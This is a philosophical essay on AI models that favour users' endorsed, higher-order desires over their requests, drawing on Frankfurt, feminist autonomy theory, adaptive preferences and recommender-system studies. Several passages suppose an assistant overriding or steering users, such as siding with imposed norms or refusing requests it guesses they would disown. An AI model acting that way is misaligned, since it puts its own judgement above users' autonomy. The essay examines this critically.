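# Socially Imposed Higher-Order Desires and AI Assistants That Defer to Endorsement

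## Helping people do what they want to want

Endorsement-based assistance is help from an AI system that gives priority to the desires a person approves of, or would approve of on reflection, over the desire behind their current request. Researchers have proposed several versions of it, and the AI company Anthropic uses a limited one in the document that guides the training of its assistant, Claude. People often ask for things they wish they did not want, and software that simply supplies those things can leave them worse off by their own standards. But people learn what they ought to want from parents, churches, spouses and magazines, and some of what they learn this way looks more like somebody else's rule than their own conviction. An assistant that favors such a wish over the person's request may end up enforcing that rule. Whether it does depends partly on the philosophical question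 of what makes a desire a person's own, and partly on evidence about how other people shape what someone wishes to want.

### One request and the desires behind it

Suppose a man is trying to give up opioid painkillers that he no longer needs for pain. On Monday he tells his AI assistant to refuse if he ever asks for help getting more pills, and on Friday night he asks for that help.

His desire for the pills is a first-order desire, meaning a desire for a thing or an action. He has another first-order desire that pulls against it, the desire to stay off the pills. He also has a view about which of the two should win: he would like not to want the pills at all, and failing that he wants the desire to stay off them to be the one he acts on. That is a higher-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Philosophers mostly write "second-order", since desires about first-order desires are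 the usual case. When a person approves of one of their own desires as the one they want to act on, they endorse it, and this man endorses his desire to stay clean. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a close relative of his, the unwilling addict, the standard example in the field.)

Suppose the man changes the assistant's mind, gets the pills and takes them while judging that he would do better not to. He then shows weakness of will, or akrasia, because he acts against his own judgement of what is best. Judgement and higher-order desire can differ, since someone may judge that daily exercise would be best for her without wanting to become a person who craves it. In the man's case they agree, which is partly why the case is easy.

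A second man who uses the same pills but has no wish to stop could make the first man's Friday request word for word. An assistant might well refuse him too, because the pills are dangerous or the purchase is illegal, but the refusal would not serve any wish of his.

The first man's case is also easy because he gave an explicit instruction about exactly this request a few days earlier. Usually an assistant will have only a passing remark from weeks ago about cutting down, or no remark at all, and must then guess what the person would approve of after thinking it over. Philosophers call this idealisation, which means replacing a person's present desires with the ones they would have if they were better informed or more reflective. The phrase "endorse on reflection" is broad enough to cover the instruction, the remark and the guess. The more an assistant has to guess, the more somebody else's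 idea of what the person ought to want can influence the result.

### Why clicks and requests are poor guides

Much of the interest in endorsement grew out of dissatisfaction with social media feeds. A recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, learns mostly from behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and dwell time, which is how long someone lingers on an item. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophy article from Cambridge University Press, Brown (2025) argues that these signals reveal very little about second-order desires, so feeds built on them frustrate those desires by design. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or may have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, hate-watched it, or not watched it at all because a spouse had started talking.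 The platform logs twelve seconds in every case. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that an observer cannot infer preferences from choices. A smoker lighting up may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

Some of the best evidence that people mean it when they say they want to behave differently comes from an experiment that Brown reports. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Without any incentive, 78 per cent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. This is a mild form of the drug case, because people restricted their own later choices and gave something up by doing so.

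Audits of actual feeds support the same conclusion. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected. The ranking also amplified hostile, emotional tweets that users said made them feel worse about the other political side.

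Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The feed's selection from those posts had a small negative correlation with their values (−0.15), even though the system is supposed to learn what people like. Users' likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well and, among Democrats, ran slightly against them. X's ranking can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The platform may therefore be relying on behaviour that is a poor guide to users' values, when other behaviour is a decent one. Epstein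 and colleagues offer this as an explanation that fits their data and have not tested it causally.

A chat assistant has more to go on than dwell time, because users ask for what they want and can rate what they get, but ratings mislead too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might lead users to form a distorted picture of reality, hand value judgements over to the model, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm than to the average exchange. In one cluster of about fifty cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted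 or coached, and many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up is a kind of approval, so these findings are a reason to distrust approval in the moment as well as clicks. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the assistant cannot assume that a user who hands over a decision has made a mistake.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that most research on recommender systems lacks an explicit and coherent account of which preferences bear on a person's welfare. An obvious candidate is the preferences the person endorses.

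However, economists have long distrusted what people say they prefer, as Milli and colleagues note, partly because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) guarded against a similar problem in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They interviewed twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 whom they had selected because each engaged with poorer news than they said they wanted, so the study cannot show how common the gap is. They had participants design a better feed for an invented person instead of for themselves, to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good to others. The precaution is sensible, and taking it means accepting that what people say they want may partly reflect what they think other people expect of them.

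### Designs that aim at endorsement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Claude is not meant to foster dependence on itself, but any useful tool creates some, and the document treats reliance as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Somebody who asks for a piece of code may have no interest in learning to write it, and then Claude can just write it, but the situation is different if the person has said they want to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life.

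This is much narrower than a rule that endorsed desires override present requests. In the same pages, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh a user's immediate desires alongside their final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. As an example of respecting autonomy, they say that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. The objection therefore applies to Anthropic's approach mainly when Claude's guess about what someone would endorse decides how it responds.

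Askell and colleagues expected to revise the text, but there is no sign yet that Anthropic has replaced it. In late November 2026, Anthropic's online version, *Claude's Constitution*, still opened with the January preface and no notice of a revision. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), last modified in October, still presents the January document as the new constitution.

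Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) is more ambitious. This self-described rough research note, from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines five tools meant to bring users closer to their "most endorsed selves". One is a feed that asks people a few days later which items were worth their time. Another, the "guardian angel", targets "endorsement later, not momentary impulse". It runs on top of a person's mail, chat and documents and looks for signs that they are about to act against their stated values, or are too tired or rushed to decide well. It then escalates from a faint visual cue to an explicit warning, with an option to alert a trusted third party.

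Forethought recognizes some of the danger. It warns of similar tools that would constrain or manipulate people, and grants that guardian angels could come across as paternalistic. It also imagines a coach that would help a user separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want", which is nearly the distinction the objection depends on, but it leaves open how the coach would do this. The option of alerting a trusted third party is also less reassuring if that person is the one applying the pressure.

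Brown mostly recommends that systems ask users what they want. Platforms could survey their users, let them choose between feeds, or give them a recommender they can instruct in ordinary language. Platforms would then not have to guess what users want from dwell time, but asking does not help when a user sincerely repeats what their family taught them to say.

### The objection

One of Brown's own examples, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, shows how the problem arises. She regrets the choice and would rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and instead endorses forging her own path. An assistant that backed her endorsed desire would help her stop following her parents' plan.

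In the reverse case, a student does not want the career her parents chose for her but wishes she did. Her parents may have pressed as hard as the lawyer's, but here the pressure shaped the higher-order desire and not the first-order one. The same rule of deferring to higher-order desires that leads the assistant to help free the lawyer from parental pressure would lead it to side with the student's parents.

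Three other examples raise the same difficulty. A dieter wants to eat a piece of cake but wishes they didn't want to. A gay believer whose religious community condemns same-sex relationships wishes they didn't want one. A wife who often disagrees with her husband wishes she were more deferential to him.

Any of the four might hold an imposed desire, which is a higher-order desire that other people's pressure produced and that the person has not made their own. The definition needs both conditions because influence alone does not make a desire imposed. Everybody picks up higher-order desires from other people, and the man giving up painkillers may have got his from a worried sister. Brown makes a similar point about advice, saying that parents and friends often help people find desires they can endorse, as when a mother asks a son set on oncology how he would feel about breaking bad news several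 times a month. People disagree about what it takes to make a desire one's own, and the answer affects which desires count as imposed.

The objection runs as follows.

1. An endorsement-based assistant ranks the desire a person endorses above the desire behind the person's request.
2. Other people impose some endorsements: their pressure produced the wish, and the person has not made it their own.
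3. In those cases, the ranking advances the other people's norm against the person.
4. The assistant cannot reliably tell which cases these are.

Therefore a person's endorsement does not, by itself, justify the assistant in overriding the person's request.

Premise 1 holds by definition for a pure version of the design, but only in part for Claude. Premise 2 claims very little, since a single real case would make it true, but the importance of the conclusion depends heavily on how many cases there are. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) offers some support, even though it makes reflective endorsement one of the goals that AI systems should meet as they influence what people want. It points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how gendered and racial power shapes preferences about work, care, risk, self-advocacy and obedience, as in the wife's case. The objection, however,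 requires that social influence also shape people's wishes about their own desires.

Premise 3 is more contestable than it looks. In claiming that the norm works against the person, it assumes that the request represents that person better than the endorsement does. But first-order desires have social histories too, and the dieter's taste for cake may be partly due to advertising. A defender of endorsement can fairly ask why the craving should count as the dieter's own if the wish to be free of it does not.

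The objection depends mostly on premise 4. If an assistant could tell imposed endorsements from the rest, it could follow the man's wish about the painkillers and set the imposed ones aside, and the objection would fail. But the man, the dieter and the believer could all say "I wish I didn't want this so much, please don't let me", even though their positions are very different.

The objection shows only that an assistant needs some reason beyond endorsement to override a request. It does not show that the assistant should always do as it is told. Requests can mislead too, as the evidence on feeds and ratings suggests, and pressure can shape a request as easily as an endorsement. For example, pressure might lead the lawyer to ask for help with her next brief. In the painkiller case there are two further reasons for an override, the man's explicit instruction and the physical danger, so the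 objection barely applies. The dieter could also give an explicit instruction. The assistant would then have a reason to comply, because adults may bind themselves in advance, but the instruction would not settle whose wish it was.

This objection often comes with a stronger claim, that such help entrenches the pressure, meaning that acting on a desire makes it harder for the person to question or drop it later. On this view, an assistant that steers the student back towards her parents' choice every evening would not only frustrate her that evening but also make her less likely ever to doubt the plan. That is a causal prediction that needs separate support, and the four premises would stand even if it were false.

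There is some reason to take the prediction seriously. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations in which values became locked in when assistants followed users' past preferences. Neither covers cases where an assistant helped someone carry out an imposed wish. Such help could also have the opposite effect. A student who gets real help in trying the career her parents chose may find out within a term that she was never going to want it.

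## Does endorsing a desire make it one's own?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard argument for treating endorsed desires as more truly a person's own. If he is right, an assistant that sides with the desires a person endorses is siding with the person. However, he deliberately set no condition on where an endorsement comes from.

### Frankfurt's account

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asks what separates persons from other creatures that have desires. He begins with first-order desires, which he defines broadly enough to include desires that are faint, unconscious, or weaker than an opposing desire. He uses "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move them if they acted.

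Frankfurt then turns to desires about desires. Suppose a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly make sure he can't. He wants to have the desire but doesn't want it to become his will. Someone else might want to be moved to act by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt calls this second kind of wish a second-order volition, and he thinks that having such volitions is what makes someone a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". Animals and small children are wantons, and adults sometimes are too. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

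On Frankfurt's definition, a person can have a second-order volition in favour of a desire only if they already have that desire. A student who wishes she wanted the career her parents chose, but feels no pull towards it, therefore does not yet have such a volition.

Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three addicts who have the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict, like the man with the painkillers, wants to act on his desire to refrain, but his craving is always stronger. Both desires are his in the ordinary sense, but by identifying with one he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, so he can say, oddly but intelligibly, that the force driving him to the drug is not his. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.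 His will is not free, since he would act on the craving whatever he preferred. But he also wants to act on it, so Frankfurt says that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

Frankfurt says in a footnote that there is no essential restriction on the basis for a second-order volition. He allows that a person may form one capriciously, without serious thought or a moral point of view.

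Frankfurt later added a further requirement, which he called wholeheartedness. People can be as divided about their second-order desires as about their first-order ones, and he had already warned in the 1971 paper that someone with an unresolved conflict at that level may end up with no volition at all. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, lectures he gave at Stanford in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) describes people as wholehearted when they do what they want, from the desire they want to be moved by, and that desire doesn't conflict with any higher one. He writes that he cannot conceive of greater freedom than this. He also calls this unity "purely structural", meaning that it implies nothing about what the person wants.

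In these lectures, Frankfurt describes desires that a person rejects as outlaws, with no claim at all on what the person does. He imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt thinks this desire gives the father no reason to shoot, not even a weak one that much better reasons outweigh.

### Why it appeals as a rule for an assistant

The theory explains why refusing a request can respect the person who made it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar view in the 1970s, wanted to say which decisions deserve protection from paternalism. A decision that follows from someone's values deserves that protection even when others would have chosen differently. A weak-willed decision, like that of the man who asks on Friday for the pills he swore off on Monday, has a weaker claim to it.

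Deferring to endorsement also seems to spare an assistant's makers from having to decide what a good life is. The assistant can help one user keep a fast and another build muscle without taking a position on either goal. It only needs information about which desires each user endorses, which users can often provide. This is a considerable attraction for a company with customers of every religion and none.

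Taken literally, though, the theory is more drastic than most of the designs described earlier, because it gives no weight to a desire the user has disowned. *Free Agency* (Watson 1975) contrasts a man who chooses celibacy because he thinks it will be the more fulfilling life with one who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man gives up something he values for something he values more, while the second sees no loss. If an assistant adopted the second man's view of himself, it would find no drawback in a plan that left him alone for life.

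### Why should a second-order desire speak for the person?

Watson mainly objects that a second-order volition is just another desire. If a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to act on that desire, he has two conflicting desires, and nothing yet shows that the second should prevail. Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order volitions, having several and not caring which prevails. A third-order volition might settle the matter, but the same question arises about third-order volitions, and so on without end.

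Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 paper. He argued that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to declaring that the series stops there.

Frankfurt made two more attempts, which Peeters (2016) traces in detail in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In a 1987 essay, he admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and compared it to checking a sum. Someone can always add up a column of figures again, but if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one, he can stop without being arbitrary. In 1992 Frankfurt turned to what he called satisfaction, in which a person's mind as a whole has no tendency to change its condition. The absence of a tendency is not a further desire,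 so it leaves nothing for a still higher desire to approve.

Peeters grants that both moves stop the regress, which seems right, but they do much less to explain why the desire at the top should have authority. The arithmetic comparison helps show the problem. A man who learned as a child that seven eights are fifty-four can recheck his sum many times and get the same wrong total without feeling any conflict. Someone else can at least point to the right answer. Frankfurt denies that this kind of correction is possible for what matters in a person's life, because he thinks things are important to people only through what they already care about. The authority of the top desire then has to rest entirely on the person's lack of doubt.

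Two other critics also object to the ranking, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Irving Thalberg argued in 1978 that it gives the higher parts of the self unjustified priority. Marilyn Friedman argued in 1986 that it begs the question by assuming a "true self", untouched by outside causes, at the top of the hierarchy. She proposed integrating desires of different orders, with no level automatically taking priority. On a model like hers, a dieter's pleasure in food could presumably count against the wish to be rid of that pleasure, just as the wish could count against the pleasure.

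Frankfurt has a fair reply to Friedman. In the 1987 essay he says that a person who makes such a decision "constitutes himself". His account therefore doesn't need a true self that exists before the decision and directs it, because people partly make themselves by deciding which desires to side with.

People also side with one desire over another because of how it makes them look. David Velleman, another of Frankfurt's critics, thought that we tend to mistake our ideal of ourselves for our actual selves. His example was Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought that something like Frankfurt's remedy had made the man ill. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness but identification does not, and that the unwilling addict knows about his craving. This answers the Rat Man example, but not one of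 Peeters's own, in which a pupil envies a rival's better grade and identifies with his own desire to congratulate the rival. The pupil knows he is envious. He sides against his envy because he wants other people, and himself, to see him as a good sport, so his endorsement follows his audience's standard.

Watson's own solution is to look at what a person values, meaning the principles and aims that the person would, in a cool and honest moment, say make up a good and defensible life. Values have authority because they express the person's judgement about what is worth doing, whatever their place in a hierarchy of desires. Watson adds that wanting something because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it. In his example, someone who learned from childhood to think that divorce is always wrong still recoils from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in the marriage. The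 recoil may come with guilt and moral language, but, like hunger, it does not express the person's judgement.

This helps with people who still feel guilty about things they no longer believe are wrong. If a user says "I feel terrible about wanting to leave," an assistant should not assume that the user thinks leaving would be wrong. But this doesn't help with people who learned a rule and now believe it, because even when calm they will sincerely state it as their own view.

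### When upbringing supplies the endorsement

Hyun (1999) states this second problem in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*. Appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee that a choice expresses someone's autonomy, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced the higher-order desires too. The usual illustration is a hypnotist who implants a second-order volition overnight. The subject wakes up with a desire he approves of, feels no conflict, and passes Frankfurt's test. Upbringing can also instill higher-order desires, though more slowly and usually more kindly.

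Frankfurt accepts this consequence. He holds that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with parts of them, whoever or whatever put those parts there. Responsibility depends on "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", whereas Aristotle thought people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. Frankfurt also allows that blind chance could produce a perfectly free will. He had already written in his 1971 paper that one person may be morally responsible for acting of his own free will while someone else is also responsible for his having done so.

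A good reason to take this view is that every desire can be traced to causes outside the person who has it, so a rule that disqualified desires on that basis would disqualify all of them. Under such a rule, neither the craving nor the resolve of the man giving up painkillers would count as his own, whereas Frankfurt's theory at least allows people some desires of their own.

Still, his reply is weaker as a guide for assistants than as a theory of responsibility. He illustrates it in a footnote with a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made into an addict. As far as the example goes, that person implanted the craving but left the addict to decide for himself whether to approve of it. In the hypnotist's case, and perhaps in the case of a strict upbringing, the outsider also supplied the approval.

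Frankfurt also requires little for acceptance. He describes identification as the default condition, something most people do without noticing, and he says that people can consent to their motives "in weary resignation". That may suit his purposes, since people who go along with their motives can hardly disclaim what they do. But by this standard, a daughter who gives up after arguing with her family for ten years would also count as accepting her motives.

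In an essay on Frankfurt's work, Scanlon separates the question of when someone is open to moral criticism for a desire from the question of what makes the desire fully that person's own, part of who they are. An assistant needs an answer to the second question, or to a further question about which desires it should help to strengthen. It may well be fair to hold the daughter responsible for what she does after giving in, but that gives an assistant no reason to help her family finish changing what she wants.

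Some philosophers keep Frankfurt's hierarchy but add a condition on how the desire arose, what information the person has, or what the person wants. A later section covers these revisions.

### The Deferential Wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, challenges the theory without involving a hypnotist. The wife buys the clothes her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses, has sex when he is in the mood and moves to another city for his job. He does not defer to her in other matters in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his.

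Andrea Westlund points out that this woman shows no sign of ambivalence and seems to identify wholeheartedly with her wish to defer, so by Frankfurt's standard her preference is autonomous. Many feminist philosophers find this hard to believe, partly because systems that expect women to be servile also produce women who approve of being servile. Susan Babbitt goes furthest, holding that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of herself and that the concept of autonomy doesn't apply to such a self.

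Babbitt's conclusion is risky, because people who think a woman has no autonomy may feel entitled to decide for her. Uma Narayan, who writes about women living in seclusion in an Indian Muslim community, objects to treating such women as dupes. She would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. The Deferential Wife meets a standard like hers, so Frankfurt's result looks like less of a problem for his view. But Narayan wants to limit the state's power to interfere with people's choices. Her argument gives an assistant a good reason not to refuse the wife's requests or lecture her about feminism, but no reason to help the wife become more deferential than she already is.

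Hill's wife is a less troublesome case for an assistant than the wife described in the first section, because what Hill's wife asks for and what she endorses are the same. The wife in the first section still disagrees with her husband and wishes she didn't. An endorsement-based assistant would act on that wish, perhaps by helping her soften her messages or talk herself out of her objections. If it succeeded completely, she would become like Hill's wife. By Frankfurt's measure, her will would become freer with each disagreement she gave up, because she would have one less conflict between what she wants and what she wants to want.

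*It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on theories like Frankfurt's, imagines a woman whose two levels of desire conflict and who could, with enough therapy, bring the lower level into line with the higher. But she could reach the same harmony by dropping her wish to defer and keeping her opinions. Frankfurt's theory counts both outcomes as freedom and gives her no way to choose between them, so a rule of always changing the first-order desire makes the choice for her.

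### Mimi and Larry

The most concise test of the theory is a pair of examples from a 2009 blog post that introduces second-order desires to beginners. Mimi is addicted to heroin, hates wanting it, and may go into rehab to stop. Larry was taught growing up that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong. He is attracted to his friend Ted, is repelled when he notices it, and desperately wants the attraction to go away.

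Mimi and Larry each have a strong first-order desire but want a different desire to guide their actions. Suppose, for simplicity, that both are wholehearted about this. Frankfurt's theory then has to treat them alike, so neither Mimi's craving nor Larry's attraction counts as truly their own.

Most readers will probably judge the two cases differently, as the post's author did. They will say that Mimi's real self is the one that wants to be rid of heroin, but that Larry is a gay man whose upbringing gave him somebody else's disgust. Their desires have the same structure, so if both judgements are correct, that structure cannot determine which desires are a person's own.

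Upbringing can't be the whole difference either, since Mimi's parents presumably told her that heroin was bad.

One way to defend the theory is to deny that Larry's and Mimi's desires have the same structure. Perhaps Larry has no basic desire to stop being gay, but wants to do what is right and mistakenly believes that being gay is wrong. If so, correcting the belief would end the conflict. This is plausible, and several people who discussed the post said something like it. But Mimi's wish rests on a belief too. If there were a form of heroin that did her no harm and left the rest of her life intact, she might mind the craving much less. On this account, the two cases differ because her belief about heroin is true and his belief about homosexuality is false. That may be right, but an assistant can say so only by taking a position on sexual morality, and Frankfurt's theory was appealing because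 it would let the assistant avoid taking one.

A stricter follower of Frankfurt could accept the unwelcome result that the attraction really is alien to Larry, and say that people resist it because they confuse what is his own with what would be good for him. This view is consistent, but it makes endorsement much less useful as a rule for assistants. If a desire can be fully Larry's own even when a decent friend would not help him act on it, then an assistant cannot decide what to do just by learning that he endorses it.

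It isn't obvious which of Larry's desires belongs on which level. Someone could describe his disgust as a first-order reaction, a learned flinch that makes him avoid Ted, and his occasional wish to be free of it as the higher-order desire. A real Larry might describe himself differently after church than after a drink. An assistant that had saved only one of those descriptions would have a clear but misleading record of what he endorses.

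Readers' own values may also affect how they judge the two cases. A reader who shared Larry's upbringing might think his wish to be rid of the attraction was the best thing about him. Readers who disagree may simply be calling the desires they approve of his real ones. Psychologists have tested this possibility in experiments on how people judge someone's true self, which this report discusses later in connection with an assistant's own norms. So either something beyond structure makes the two cases different, or the difference lies in the people judging them.

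### Huckleberry Finn

Lecture notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College prompt students to think of someone who wishes they lacked a first-order desire but would be freer if they acted on it. Larry is one candidate, and Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* is another.

Huck is a boy in the American South before the Civil War, travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone who taught Huck right from wrong taught him that helping a runaway slave is theft, and he believes it. His conscience torments him, so he resolves to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it. He thinks this is because he is weak.

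This reverses the usual case of weakness of will, because Huck's judgement is terrible and his action is good. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in work that began with Timothy Schroeder, calls this inverse akrasia. She argues in part that Huck doesn't do right by luck, as he might if he had been too lazy to report Jim. On the raft he has talked with Jim, heard his hopes for his family and come to see him as a person much like himself. He is responding to a real reason not to betray Jim, though he has no theory that would let him recognise it as one. Arpaly concludes that Huck deserves credit for his action, and that his considered judgement is a poor guide to what he cares about.

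Arpaly makes a similar point with a less dramatic character, a graduate student called Emily who has always judged that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily becomes restless and miserable in the programme and eventually leaves, convinced that she is being irrational. Arpaly thinks she may be acting more rationally than she realises, because her unhappiness reflects many real signs that chemistry doesn't suit her, even though she has never put them together into an argument. Someone who wishes she wanted the career her parents chose could be in much the same position.

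Frankfurt's defenders could reply that Huck perhaps does endorse his loyalty to Jim in the end. Later in the novel he writes a letter revealing where Jim is, and for a moment feels clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim standing watch in his place to let him sleep, and he tears up the letter, saying "All right, then, I'll go to hell". That sounds very like a decisive commitment. But he still thinks this loyalty wicked, and he was already protecting Jim well before this, when he would have disowned the impulse if anyone had asked. In later work, Frankfurt says that people cannot choose what they love, and that love creates reasons. On that view Huck may have had reason to protect Jim because he loved him, whatever he told himself about it. This reading is attractive, but it shifts authority from endorsement towards what a person actually cares about, and people can be mistaken about what they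 care about.

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy, and that people act autonomously when their actions come from what they are substantively committed to. On this account, caring connects people's passing desires to those commitments, whether or not they have appraised themselves.

An assistant that deferred to the desires Huck endorsed could have done real harm. His stated goal was to do right as he understood it, and he had written the letter telling Miss Watson where to find Jim. With evidence that Huck tended to lose his nerve, a helpful assistant might have offered to send the letter for him before he could change his mind.

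This doesn't mean that a disowned desire is usually the better guide. Mimi's craving for heroin is little evidence of what she values, and people are often right to be ashamed of an impulse to hurt someone. Huck's loyalty, unlike the craving, grew out of weeks of attention to another person, and it fits with much else that he notices and does. A believer's longing for a partner may have developed in a similar way, but an assistant that ignores the longing because he has disowned it is unlikely to find out.

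## Adaptive preferences and internalised norms

Larry and Huck each disapprove of one of their own desires because of what other people taught them. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have studied a related problem called adaptive preferences, in which limited or unjust options shape a person's preferences so that she comes to want what is available or expected. Most of the standard examples are first-order, such as a person who stops wanting something she can't get, but Larry never stopped wanting Ted.

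### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) begins with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, tells himself they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster criticises utilitarianism, at least the kind that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he was sure he would never get them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

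Elster thinks the change happens "behind the back" of the person, through an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A fox who tried the grapes and found them sour would also stop wanting them, but because he had learned something about them. Elster also contrasts this unconscious change with character planning, in which someone sees that her options are limited and deliberately changes her wants to ones she can satisfy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives the example of a woman who is always hungry and trains herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more of it. Elster thinks character planning is good for a person's autonomy, or at least does not harm it as the fox's self-deception does.

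Colburn uses covert influence to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning. He argues that the difference can't just be that character planning is conscious, because people don't plan to become hungry or sleepy either, and nobody thinks those desires threaten autonomy. A preference is covertly influenced when its explanation is hidden from the person and has to be, because it would no longer be the right explanation if she knew it. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it because it is nice. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may find other reasons to want it, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, they can't carry on exactly as before. Similarly, the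 fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

In a footnote, Colburn adds the complication that someone who has failed to change her own wants might ask an expert in covert persuasion to change them for her. She would know she had chosen this, even though the expert's techniques would be hidden from her. A person who asked an assistant to wean them off a desire by quietly adjusting what they see would be doing much the same thing.

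### Getting used to hardship

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with real deprivation than with fables like Elster's fox. He argued that people's reports of their own welfare can't be the only measure of it, because people can be wrong about how they are doing. His best-known evidence is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* (Karavolas, 2017), a University of Sydney honours thesis, recounts that nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Yet widows were among the worst-off people in that society and often lacked basic nutrition.

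Karavolas objects that the survey doesn't reveal a preference, because the widows were wrong about how ill they were and did not prefer bad health to good. This seems right, and it affects what would help. A widow who mistakenly thinks she is well needs a medical examination, and once she has the results she may want treatment as much as anyone.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's cases come closer to a change in what people want. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with her abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was "painful and bad", but also part of a woman's lot that came with depending on men and leaving her own family for her husband's home (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Another woman, Jayamma, accepted that she would earn less than others for heavier work at a brick kiln, with no chance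 of promotion.

These women differ from the fox, who once wanted the grapes and gave them up. Someone who has grown up assuming that husbands hit their wives may never have thought she could have a marriage without violence, which is why Nussbaum and Sen speak of lifelong habituation. Vasanti also still thought being hit was bad, but she no longer expected anything else. Nussbaum has a list of capabilities that she thinks every human life needs, including bodily health and bodily integrity, so she can say that Vasanti is deprived without first asking whether Vasanti is dissatisfied.

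The feminist philosopher Ann Cudd uses the stronger term "deformed desires" for cases where oppressed people come to desire the things that oppress them, and turn away from goods and even needs that they would otherwise want. Anita Superson and other feminists who write about rational choice tend to assume that such desires are incompatible with autonomy, or at least that they arise only in people whose autonomy is already damaged.

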